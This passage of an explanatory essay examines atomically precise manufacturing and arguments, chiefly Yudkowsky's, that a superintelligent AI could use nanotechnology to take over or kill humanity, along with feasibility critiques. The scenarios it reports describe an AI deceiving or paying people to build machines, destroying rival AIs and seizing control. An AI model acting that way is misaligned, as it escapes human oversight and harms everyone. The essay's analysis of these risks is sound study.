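# Nanotechnology weapons as a route from advanced AI to catastrophe, and the problem of defence

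## What atomically precise manufacturing means

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way of making large objects with machinery that controls where each molecular building block bonds. Nobody has built such machinery. Some writers on AI risk argue that a very capable AI could design it, and that weapons made with it could kill or disempower most of humanity before anyone could respond.

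People also use the word "nanotechnology" for APM, and for much else that has little to do with this claim. The "nano" comes from the nanometre, which is a billionth of a metre. An atom is a few tenths of a nanometre across, a typical protein several nanometres, and a bacterium about a thousand. The engineer K. Eric Drexler did more than anyone to shape the idea of APM. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of his popular 1986 book, Drexler (2006) writes that an atom is about one ten-thousandth the size of a bacterium, which is about one ten-thousandth the size of a mosquito. A cube of diamond as wide as a bacterium holds more than a hundred billion atoms, which leaves plenty of room for small machinery.

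### Four things that share a name

Most of what is now called nanotechnology is work on nanomaterials, such as fine particles, thin coatings and carbon nanotubes. Their useful properties come from structure on the nanometre scale, but manufacturers make them in bulk, without machines that position individual atoms. In a letter added to the 2006 edition, Drexler recalls that researchers already studying such materials attracted much more interest once they called their work nanotechnology. Public funding went to nanotechnology in this wider sense. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into APM as a possible source of catastrophe, noted that the 2015 federal budget included more than $1.5 billion for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, but it saw no focused research effort towards APM.

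Cells contain working molecular machines. Proteins in muscle pull on protein filaments. A rotary motor turns the tail that drives a bacterium through water. The ribosome, an assembly of RNA and protein, builds the cell's proteins by following instructions copied from DNA. Drexler (1981) started from these machines in his original proposal, *Molecular engineering*. He matched the parts of a factory with counterparts in the cell (collagen for cables, the bacterial motor for motors, the binding sites of enzymes for clamps). People would first learn to design new proteins, then build machines from them, and then use those machines to build a second generation from tougher materials that could work without water.

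In 1981, chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which was an obvious obstacle to designing new ones. Drexler replied that engineers did not need to predict how natural proteins fold, only to design some that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be about 10^600 to choose from. This calculation shows that usable sequences exist, but not how to find them. For that, Drexler looked to better computer simulation and to chemical features, such as well-placed charges and cross-links, that a designer could use to hold a fold in place.

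*Engines of Creation* called the second generation "assemblers", microscopic robots that build structures molecule by molecule. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce a description of one: a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a device behind it that reads instructions from a tape, and conveyors that bring in molecules. Swarms of assemblers would cooperate to make large things. They could also make more assemblers, which led to the fear of "grey goo", in which replicators (machines that copy themselves from materials and energy around them) consume the living world. Critics often took the book to promise a device that could make anything, and one of its section headings was "Universal Assemblers". But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler pointed out that the book had also said assemblers could not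 build everything that could exist.

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of a doctoral thesis at MIT, analysed a fixed factory instead of the swarm described six years earlier. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, compares the factory's size to a microwave oven. In this design, simple chemicals go in at one end, and ten stages of progressively larger machines join molecules into blocks, blocks into components and components into a finished object. Proponents call this a nanofactory. By then Drexler thought tiny self-copying robots were needlessly complicated. The machines inside a nanofactory are specialised and fixed in place, and none can reproduce alone, although the factory as a whole could make the parts for another factory.

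APM today usually means the nanofactory. Drexler thinks the case for it is stronger than the case for the assemblers he described in 1986, but scientists still dispute whether physics allows either.

### Mechanosynthesis and diamondoid

Suppose a chemist has a molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and wants to replace one of them, at a particular spot, with a pair of carbon atoms. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because the reagent drifts and reacts wherever it fits, and many of the hydrogens react with it in much the same way. Mechanosynthesis instead controls where the reaction happens by positioning the reactive tools mechanically. A mechanical arm uses one tool to pull off the chosen hydrogen. Another tool, carrying two reactive carbon atoms on its tip, presses them against the bare spot until they bond, then withdraws and leaves them behind. The arm collects a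 fresh tool, moves over by an atom's width or so, and repeats. In 2026 experimenters performed steps much like this with pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon surface, but far more slowly than a factory would need.

Heat makes everything at this scale jitter, which limits accuracy. A flexible arm jitters further than a stiff one, so it is more likely to make a bond in the wrong place. Drexler therefore designed short, thick arms of very stiff material. In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler estimated that this design could keep errors as low as one in a trillion operations.

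The stiff material is "diamondoid", a word with two meanings. Chemists use it for a family of small molecules found naturally in petroleum, which Zhang (2013), in *Diamondoid Molecules*, describes as cage-like hydrocarbons with a structure like diamond's and hydrogen capping their outer bonds. Chevron researchers reported the larger ones in 2003, and Foresight Institute's *Diamondoid next big thing in nanotechnology* gives their size as one to two nanometres. APM proponents use the word much more broadly. *What is a Nanofactory?*, from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers who want to build one, applies it to any stiff solid with a dense three-dimensional network of strong bonds, including diamond, silicon carbide, sapphire and carbon nanotubes. Extracting diamondoids from crude oil is therefore not progress towards building machines from diamondoid in this broader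 sense.

### The soft and hard routes

A nanofactory would consist of parts that only a nanofactory, or something close to one, could make. Proponents have suggested two ways to build the first nanofactory.

The soft route begins with proteins and DNA. Drexler's version, as Open Philanthropy recorded it in 2015, starts with a kind of 3D printer that assembles itself in water from biological molecules. Its head moves along three axes in steps of about a nanometre, controlled by external light signals. The head strips protective chemical groups from chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the water then stick only to those sites. Such a printer would be too floppy to position small molecules, but it could build stiffer and more capable devices. In later devices, machinery would first control a molecule's position while random motion in the water still oriented it. Eventually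 machinery would control both, and the devices could work without water. Drexler admitted to having written little about that last transition.

The hard route does not use biology. It starts from scanning probe microscopes, which hold a very sharp tip close enough to a surface to sense single atoms and sometimes to move them. IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name in atoms. The Nanofactory Collaboration wants to go directly from such tips to building in diamond. It says this would require reliable diamond mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly of the resulting parts, millions of assembly lines running in parallel, and software to design the machines. It dates the first comprehensive description of such a path to 2025.

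Drexler says that soft materials are fairly simple to fabricate but difficult to design with, while stiff ones are simple to design with but nobody can yet make the parts. Among the scientists Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone thought the soft route more promising, while Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with probe microscopes, was more enthusiastic about the stiff one. Jones, however, doubted that soft machines could ever lead to stiff ones.

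### The performance figures in *Nanosystems*

*Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that, in words Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, transcribes, "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable". They are the results of calculation, and nobody has measured them in a working device. These are the ones that matter most for manufacturing:

| Capability | Claimed figure | For comparison |
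|---|---|---|
| Placing reactive molecules | To within about 0.1 nanometres | A bond between carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long |
| Mechanosynthesis | Over 1 million operations per device per second | A fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules per second |
| Output | A 1 kg object in under 10,000 seconds | 10,000 seconds is about 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Growth | Capital stock doubles in under 10,000 seconds | An economy growing 3% a year takes about 23 years to double |

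*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper on how the parts of such a factory might fit together, estimates that a single device performing a million operations a second would take more than a billion years to build one gram. A gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so placing one atom per operation would take 5 × 10^16 seconds, or 1.6 billion years. To build a kilogram in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10^15 such devices working at once. Freitas and Merkle estimate that thousands of manipulator arms could fit in a cubic micrometre, so the arms would take up only a few cubic centimetres.

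The doubling time follows from the same numbers. In 10,000 seconds, one device places ten billion atoms. The factory can therefore make its own mass in that time if it contains no more than ten billion atoms per device, including the frame, conveyors, power supply and cooling. Rintamaki gives the size of the arm in *Nanosystems* as about four million atoms, which leaves nearly all of the ten billion for everything else. The calculation assumes that the factory can make every kind of part it contains, and that feedstock, electricity and cooling keep up.

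For weapons, the doubling time matters more than precision or strength, because it determines how many weapons an owner can have and how soon, rather than how good each one is. Someone who started with a one-kilogram factory and used every cycle to make more factories would have about a tonne of them after ten doublings, or 28 hours, and about a million tonnes after thirty, or about three and a half days. Those factories could then switch to making weapons and produce their own weight in them every few hours. In practice, shortages of energy and raw material would slow the growth well before it reached a million tonnes. Drexler has guessed that a nanofactory would use perhaps five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy for the chemistry, which is on the same scale as smelting metal from ore. Making a million tonnes of anything at that energy use per tonne would take a great many power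 stations.

The worry does not depend much on the exact figure. The Foresight Institute gives a looser estimate of doubling in "mere days or less". At one doubling a day, the same thirty doublings would take a month, still far less time than a government needs to build an arms industry. Open Philanthropy was also concerned that APM would let people produce new weapons cheaply and in quantity from a tiny manufacturing base, which could put mass production within reach of a small group.

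### Borderline cases

A ribosome comes closest to meeting the definition. It follows a programme, and it holds two molecules in position while a bond forms between them, which is very nearly mechanosynthesis. But it can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, which then folds by itself. Drexler's imagined machines would attach many kinds of molecule anywhere on a solid object. Chemists have so far made only a much more limited version of the ribosome. *Rise of the Molecular Machines* describes an artificial one from 2013 that joined amino acids into a chain of three.

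In DNA origami, the precision comes from the designer's choice of DNA sequences, which fold together into a planned three-dimensional shape. According to Drexler, by 2006 people could design and make a million-atom structure in a working day. The strands pair up as they jostle in solution, with no machinery to guide the bonding, and the products are far too small to see. Open Philanthropy therefore does not count the technique as APM, although it is one of the more likely starting points for the soft route.

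A chip factory has the opposite shortcomings. It follows a detailed digital design and makes objects large enough to hold. But the light and chemicals it uses to shape material act on large numbers of atoms at once, so two transistors of the same design differ in their atomic details. It also cannot make its own equipment.

The bacterium is the most instructive of these cases because it shows that molecular machinery can already copy itself quickly. *Escherichia coli* in a rich broth can double in about 20 minutes, roughly eight times faster than the factory Drexler describes in *Nanosystems*. Its range of products is limited, however. Genetic engineers can make it produce a new protein, but it works in water at mild temperatures with the chemistry it inherited, and no cell makes even a diamond fibre. The claim for APM is that one machine could combine growth at something like a bacterium's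 pace with a wider range of products than modern industry can make.

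## The argument that advanced AI could use it to cause a catastrophe

The best-known versions of this argument come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Yudkowsky usually tells it as a story about a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The reasoning behind the story comes down to six premises:

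1. Physics permits machines far more capable than living cells.
2. An AI could design such machines quickly.
3. The AI, or people using it, could get the first ones made.
4. Production could then grow fast, and without anyone noticing.
5. Weapons made this way could kill or disempower most people.
6. Defenders could not respond in time.

Besides its six premises, the argument assumes that either the people who control an AI want to do great harm or the AI itself has goals that conflict with human survival. Yudkowsky argues separately that an AI would probably have such goals.

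One can accept some of these premises and doubt others. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, write that APM may not be feasible, but that its effects on society could be dramatic if it is. The premises about speed have to be assessed together, because the attacker only has to be faster than the defenders. If defenders would need five years to notice a project and find a way to stop it, an attacker who took four years in total for design, construction and growth would still win.

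The argument fails if any premise is false, so modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 26%. The figure should be somewhat higher, because the premises are not really independent. An AI clever enough to design the machines quickly would probably also be good at getting them made and hiding the work.

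### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky set out an early version of this argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He started from the speed of the human brain, whose fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and whose signals travel at about half a millionth of the speed of light. He concluded that physics would allow a brain to run a million times faster than a human one. Such a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years' in under nine hours.

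Yudkowsky thought that an AI that had to wait for human hands would look for a faster way to act on the world. He compares it to a human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would put all their effort into finding the shortest path to faster arms. For an AI, he thought the obvious choice was the manipulators described in *Nanosystems*, which would perform a million operations a second.

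The chapter calls this goal "rapid infrastructure", a means of changing the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Molecular machines would suit this because each operation is fast, and because atoms are precise, ready-made parts that the machines could use to build more of themselves. An AI that took over an ordinary arms factory would have neither advantage.

Yudkowsky then sketches one way to get there. The AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, has commercial laboratories make them, and pays or deceives someone into doing the remaining manual work. The result is a crude protein machine that can take instructions. It builds a better machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has APM. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week after the AI became able to predict how proteins fold.

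In a week, a mind running a million times faster than ours could do more than 19,000 years' worth of thinking but few experiments. The quickest laboratories Yudkowsky mentions promised delivery in three days, which leaves time for about two rounds of orders, so nearly everything would have to work at the first attempt. Yudkowsky presented the sketch as a guess and said that a real superintelligence might find a better way, adding, "I am not that smart". The chapter also warns that each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, though readers often find a detailed story more convincing.

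The premise about defenders covers rival AIs as well as people. In one of the chapter's examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its nearest rival and gets nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, which could be enough time to disable the rival's work. Yudkowsky also expected weapons to arrive before defences against them, as guns came centuries before bulletproof vests.

In this version, the AI uses atomically precise manufacturing (APM) to rearrange the solar system to suit its goals, not to build weapons in the usual sense. People die because they are made of atoms "that it can use for something else".

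### "Diamondoid bacteria"

By 2022 the story had come to involve a hidden attack. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the board, to kill everyone. Near the start it repeats the route through custom proteins and an unwitting helper, but this time the proteins form a simple nanofactory. The nanofactory builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. They spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

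The "diamondoid bacteria" in this argument would be replicators made of diamondoid, in the proponents' broad sense of the word, rather than actual bacteria. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal traced the phrase to a September 2021 post by Yudkowsky and could not find it in any scientific paper. titotal thought the term unwise because a reader who looked it up and found nothing would assume that the whole idea was invented. At least one prominent critic, Émile Torres, has cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

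The tone is also much more confident than in 2008. The "one imaginable fast pathway" of that year is now presented as the least that a sufficiently powerful AI could do, and *AGI Ruin* says such an AI "will not find it difficult" to become independent of human infrastructure. The AI would need that independence because it would soon stop running if it killed everyone while it still relied on human power stations and chip factories.

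The passage, like Drexler's account of the soft route, includes little about how a protein machine would come to build in diamondoid. titotal doubts that a floppy biological machine would make the chemistry any easier. When titotal asked Philip Moriarty, the probe-microscope physicist, about Yudkowsky's scenario, he replied that it was a very long way off, since nobody had yet used a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. His reply fairly describes people's progress on the hard route by 2023, but Yudkowsky's AI takes the soft route and does its research much faster than people do.

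*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology as a measure of how powerful an AI is. Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds a safe AI will have to use it for some drastic act that prevents everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example is a swarm of nanomachines that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He does not recommend this, and offers it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take. An AI that could do it could also kill everyone. Its developers also could not make it safe by trial and error on the task itself, because they could not risk a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology.

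### The 2025 book and the move towards biology

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely much less on diamondoid in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main claim about a conflict with superintelligence is that the AI would use methods people did not know were possible, much as an Aztec warrior could not have guessed what a gun does. For readers who find this too convenient, they give examples from nature.

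A single-celled alga a few thousandths of a millimetre across runs on sunlight and builds a complete copy of itself, in some species within hours. Trees make wood largely out of air. Physics therefore allows tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Laboratories can already use ribosomes to make proteins, so the authors think the main obstacle to building new machinery of this kind is knowing what DNA to write. They suppose an AI that thinks at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, and their "best wild guess" is that it would need less than a week to learn this. At 10,000 times human speed, a week is about 190 years of thought, a hundredth of the thinking time the 2008 chapter allowed.

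Their main evidence is the progress in predicting how proteins fold. When the 2008 chapter appeared, some critics replied that even a superintelligence might be unable to do this. Yudkowsky answered, much as Drexler had in 1981, that the AI could choose proteins that were easy to predict. The critics were wrong about this step by a wide margin, since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which are nowhere near superintelligent, have learned to predict the shapes of almost all natural proteins.

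But a protein's shape does not tell a designer everything about what it will do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that people struggle to design new organisms because they cannot predict how proteins will interact inside a cell. It treats the remaining engineering as easy for a fast enough mind, partly because the sceptics of 2008 had not singled it out as the weak point. That is thin evidence, since the sceptics may have stopped at the first step they doubted. Yudkowsky's forecasts have also had mixed success. titotal quotes a 1999 forecast of molecular nanotechnology by 2010, although it was about human researchers, not AI.

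The book's online supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, returns to Drexler's machines and argues that biology is far from the best that physics allows. Evolution can only make small changes, nearly all of which must be useful immediately, so it would never produce a mechanical arm that did nothing until it was finished. It also builds mostly with protein, which the supplement describes as weakly held together, a claim that critics dispute. As an example of what might be possible, the supplement cites Robert Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, which in theory would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. It acknowledges that this exact design might not work.

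The supplement gives bone and wood as examples of how proteins can produce stronger materials. Cells make both by using proteins to put other substances in place. An AI could therefore design proteins that build small tools, then use those tools to make smaller and more precise ones out of stiffer materials. The replicators at the end of this process would double in number every hour, compared with every 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) in *Nanosystems*. With a lead of a few months, the first AI to have this technology might then be able to destroy all its competitors.

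All three versions of the argument start with proteins, but the 2008 and 2022 versions use them only as a step towards better machinery. The 2025 book needs only new machinery modelled on living cells, so its first premise can be weaker. Nobody disputes that physics permits machines about as capable as cells, and the open question is whether an AI could design them for its own purposes. The supplement accepts that people might call the result biotechnology. The weaker premise also leaves the AI with less capable technology. A new microbe might be a terrible weapon, but it could not make computers and power stations as a nanofactory might, and the AI would still need those if nobody were left to run them.

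The book's fictional scenario is consistent with this change. An AI called Sable releases an engineered disease, and people then depend on AI to treat it, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a tenth of the world's population dies within six months and robots take over their work. Molecular machines appear only in the story's last chapter, where the authors imagine technology close to its physical limits. They say they deliberately left general-purpose APM out of the takeover, and *Resources for Part II* adds that the scenario "isn't a prediction".

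### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky treats building nanomachines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He argues that it might do something much stranger, but it could do at least that much, and that would be enough to win. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this with someone in 1825 who works out that future explosives could be at least ten times as strong as gunpowder. The estimate would have been correct, but it would have given no hint of nuclear weapons.

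The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether an AI would choose nanomachines, but they must be achievable for the example to set a lower bound. Algae show that a tiny solar-powered machine can copy itself, but not that it could overpower everything around it while doing so. Algae have lived alongside other organisms for a very long time without wiping them out. The argument that more capable machines are possible depends on Drexler's untested calculations.

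Even if the machines are possible, a particular AI might not be able to build them. The supplement says this may be true of the first AIs to surpass humans. It still predicts that a superintelligence would succeed, on the grounds that the work is mostly thinking, and it argues elsewhere that experiments would slow a superintelligence down less than people assume.

During a disagreement in the comments on titotal's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a million superintelligences could build something like a nanofactory within a few years.

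| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Could a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory exist at all? | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Could some self-copying machine, of any material, outdo living things? | About 95% | Above 95% |
| Could a million superintelligences build a powerful one within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and titotal both said they were guessing, and they meant slightly different things by outdoing living things. Kokotajlo had in mind something dramatically better, while titotal had no idea how much better it could be. Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that the machine would be made of diamondoid. For these two, at least, the argument depended much less on whether nature had reached its limits than on how much laboratory work an AI would need and how long that would take.

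The supplement adds that nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument, because its authors think humanity would lose to a superintelligence without it.

### Takeover and misuse

So far the AI has been the one acting. The same technology could also cause a catastrophe if people used an obedient AI to develop it. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024) sets out several arguments of this sort, and names molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues as examples of technologies that AI might bring sooner. The two forms need different things from the premises:

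| Premise | Takeover: the AI acts | Misuse: people act with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Physics permits the machines | Needed | Needed |
| An AI could design them quickly | The AI must finish before anyone stops it | AI could simply speed up a human programme lasting years |
| Someone could make the first ones | The AI must find people or robots to do the work | A government has laboratories; a small group may not |
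| Production could grow fast and unseen | Needed, and it must eventually replace the human industry that keeps the AI running | A government could hide it like other weapons work |
| The weapons could kill or disempower most people | Either is enough | Most users would want to survive, so they would need weapons they could control |
| Defenders could not respond in time | The AI must beat governments and other AIs | Users must beat opponents who may have similar AI |
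| Motive | The AI's goals conflict with human survival | People want conquest or mass death, and the AI complies |

Misuse is more plausible in some respects, because it does not require a superintelligence or an AI that turns against its makers, and many people in history have wanted conquest. It is harder to see how misuse would kill nearly everyone, since few governments would have any reason to want that. A small group might want it, but would have more trouble making the weapons.

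AI Impacts notes that large projects have always needed many workers, a serious handicap when most people would refuse to join the project or would try to stop it. If AI did most of the work, a handful of people might be enough, and fewer people would know about it. titotal uses a similar point to argue against the takeover story. If an AI needed a whole nation of human helpers to build its machines, some of them would probably tell someone.

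AI Impacts also lists objections to its own arguments. One is that the arguments identify ways in which AI could raise the risk but do not show by how much. Another is that an AI that speeds up research in general should also speed up work on protection. AI Impacts includes accidents among the ways the risk could rise. These require no motive, and they become more likely as more people work with very powerful technologies, because any one of them could make a disastrous mistake.

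## Whether such machines are physically possible

No known law of nature forbids machines far more capable than living cells, and Richard Jones, the physicist who has criticised Drexler's designs in most detail, does not think those designs break one. But a design can obey the laws of physics and still not work. The dispute is over whether machines this small would keep their shape, run without overheating and make the right chemical bond nearly every time.

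### Drexler's case

Drexler started from the molecular machines in cells, which evolution produced by accident out of soft materials. As Jones recounts in *The future of nanotechnology*, Drexler argued that engineers ought to do much better because they can choose the best materials and plan ahead.

Living cells show that some molecular machines are possible, although early critics, according to Freitas and Merkle, thought that heat or quantum effects would rule out all of them. But a cell's parts drift through water until they meet, and some of its motors exploit the random jostling that a stiff machine would have to resist. Cells are therefore weak evidence that rigid arms and conveyors could work in a vacuum.

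Drexler argues that smaller machines can work faster because their parts have less distance to travel. The tip of a metre-long arm moving at one metre per second takes a second to travel the arm's own length, while the tip of an arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, takes a millionth of a second. In an exchange of letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler says that shrinking moving parts by a factor of a million therefore makes a factory a million times as productive for its mass. The shrinking also gives the parts a million times as much surface for their volume, which makes friction and sticking much more of a problem because they act at surfaces.

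### How far heat shakes a molecular arm

In 1981 Drexler wrote, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, that thermal vibrations are "a modest fraction of interatomic distances". This is easy to check. Treat the tip of an arm as a weight on a spring of stiffness k_s, measured in newtons of force per metre of movement. At absolute temperature T, heat gives the spring an average energy of kT/2 in each direction, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). A spring displaced by a distance x stores an energy of k_s x²/2. Setting the two equal gives the root-mean-square displacement, which is roughly how far the tip typically strays:

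x_rms = √(kT / k_s)

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing this by the stiffness of a stiff arm, 10 newtons per metre, and taking the square root gives a thermal displacement of 2.0 × 10^-11 metres, or 0.02 nanometres. A floppy part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre moves ten times as far, or 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the 0.154-nanometre length of the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond.

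| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement at 300 K | As a share of a bond length | How often the tip is more than half a bond length off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 nm | 132% | About 70% of the time |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | 13% | About 1 time in 6,500 |
| 40 | 0.010 nm | 7% | About 1 time in 26 trillion |

The last column assumes that displacements in a single direction follow a bell curve. Making the arm four times as stiff only halves the jitter, but it makes large errors about four billion times rarer. A fairly small increase in stiffness could therefore achieve an error rate of one in a trillion, which Drexler thought achievable, and a fairly small shortfall would prevent it. Cooling the machine to the temperature of liquid nitrogen would help about as much as the fourfold stiffening. Stiffness also depends on shape. Doubling a rod's length makes it eight times easier to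 bend at the tip, and doubling its thickness makes it sixteen times harder, which is why Drexler's arms are short and thick.

Jones accepts this way of calculating jitter. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, he says it shows that the tip of an arm can be steady to within an atom's diameter. He considers this necessary for the machines to work but doubts that it is sufficient. *Nanosystems* applies the calculation to the tip of one arm, but a factory has many moving parts, and their mountings wobble as well. If ten parts, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, were connected in a row, the tip would stray about three times as far as in the table and would be off by more than half a bond length nearly a quarter of the time.

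Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with positional uncertainty, and finds that its mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests. Jones asked specifically for a simulation of a fairly complex machine at a realistic temperature, with the mountings free to shake.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

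Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, was mainly concerned that a machine's arm could be in exactly the right place and still cause the wrong reaction.

In 1997 Smalley told Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that when a new atom joins a structure, 10 or 20 nearby atoms also have to move in particular ways. Each can move in three directions, so a builder might have to control 60 separate movements. A robot would need many fingers to do that, and because the fingers are made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. Smalley repeated both objections in 2001 in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, where he answered the question of how soon Drexler's robots will arrive with "The simple answer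 is never".

Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal that year, and in a 2003 open letter Drexler complained that no one had ever proposed such fingers. In Drexler's scheme, an arm positions a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms need no fingers to hold them because they are already bonded to each other. To make the tool let go, a designer picks a reaction in which the bond to the tool breaks first. In one of Drexler's examples, the tool presses a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists through 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the carbon to the tool, and pulls away to break the other.

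Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other, as Ho and Lee had done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. The ribosome also builds proteins without gripping individual atoms. These replies refute the finger argument as a general proof of impossibility, but they do not show that the particular reactions a nanofactory needs would work.

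Smalley then changed his argument in the exchange that Baum published. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water. He argued that a machine restricted to chemistry in water could not make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium, so it could hardly build a radio or a laser. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would take the place of a solvent or catalyst. By his calculations, suitable reactions would be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

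Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but seldom the one you want. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

The point about water was weak. Chemists run some enzymes in organic solvents, and manufacturers grow silicon crystals and diamond films without water. In 2004 Drexler wrote, in a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), that no scientist had been willing to endorse the point about water. The point about the short list was much stronger, and calculation alone cannot answer it. A short list might be enough for a factory that builds mostly in carbon and hydrogen, since it would repeat the same few steps trillions of times. But every reaction on the list would have to work at corners, edges and half-finished surfaces as well as on flat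 surfaces, and laboratories have so far performed only a few of these reactions.

Drexler and Smalley also disagreed less than the word "never" suggests. Smalley had told Pescovitz that if there were a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger, "then I think you can do it". Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate, although nearly all the money in the new US nanotechnology programme went to Smalley's kind of research.

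### Richard Jones's objections

Jones's criticisms are harder to dismiss because they concern the machines Drexler actually proposed. Soft Machines lists six problems, including jitter.

Another question is whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers draw gears and bearings with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. Real surfaces often rearrange. Some small clusters of diamond, for example, end up coated in carbon that resembles graphite. Molecular machine parts would be nearly all surface, and many of the designs have strained bonds. A reply to Jones, *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, points to adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond structure capped with hydrogen, which can melt at 270°C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. This shows that capping a surface can protect it. But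 adamantane is tiny and compact, and Jones was worried about larger parts with odd shapes, though he did not expect a limit on size as such.

Friction may be the most serious problem on the list. Drexler expected very little of it between perfect, clean diamond surfaces, and Jones agrees that it should be low by everyday standards. But the estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where he could compare them with other researchers' detailed simulations. *Nanosystems* claims that small electric motors could handle more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre. That is a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, per cubic centimetre. The book's cooling system could remove about 100 kilowatts from the same volume, so at full power the motors could lose only one part in ten thousand as heat. A factory could run its motors far below full power, but it would then lose some of the speed that makes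 the technology frightening. Extra heat would also make unstable parts more likely to rearrange.

The design for the motors is only an outline. They would work by passing electric charge between different materials across a tiny gap. The current depends so strongly on the gap's width that jitter becomes a problem again, and Drexler did not specify which materials would stay stable that close together.

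The machinery would also have to stay extremely clean, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen could react with an exposed part and wreck it. Yet a factory has to take in raw material and release finished products. *Nanosystems* sketches a device that would admit only chosen molecules. Its supporters point to similar pumps in cell membranes, but Jones notes that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they sometimes let the wrong molecule through, which a cell can tolerate. One commenter on Jones's post suggested purifying the feedstock by ordinary industrial means before it reached the factory, which seems a reasonable answer for a machine on a laboratory bench.

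Jones's last objection is that the soft route would have to lead from machines that need water and flexibility to machines that need a vacuum and stiffness. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he calls this transition completely unclear, but also says that nobody can rule it out on specific technical grounds.

Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, answered a later article by Jones by calling several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The Nanofactory Collaboration has since added his concerns, and those of Philip Moriarty, to its list of unsolved problems. Jones's position was fairly similar. He told readers of the blog that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but recommend $2 million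 for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

### What the reviews concluded

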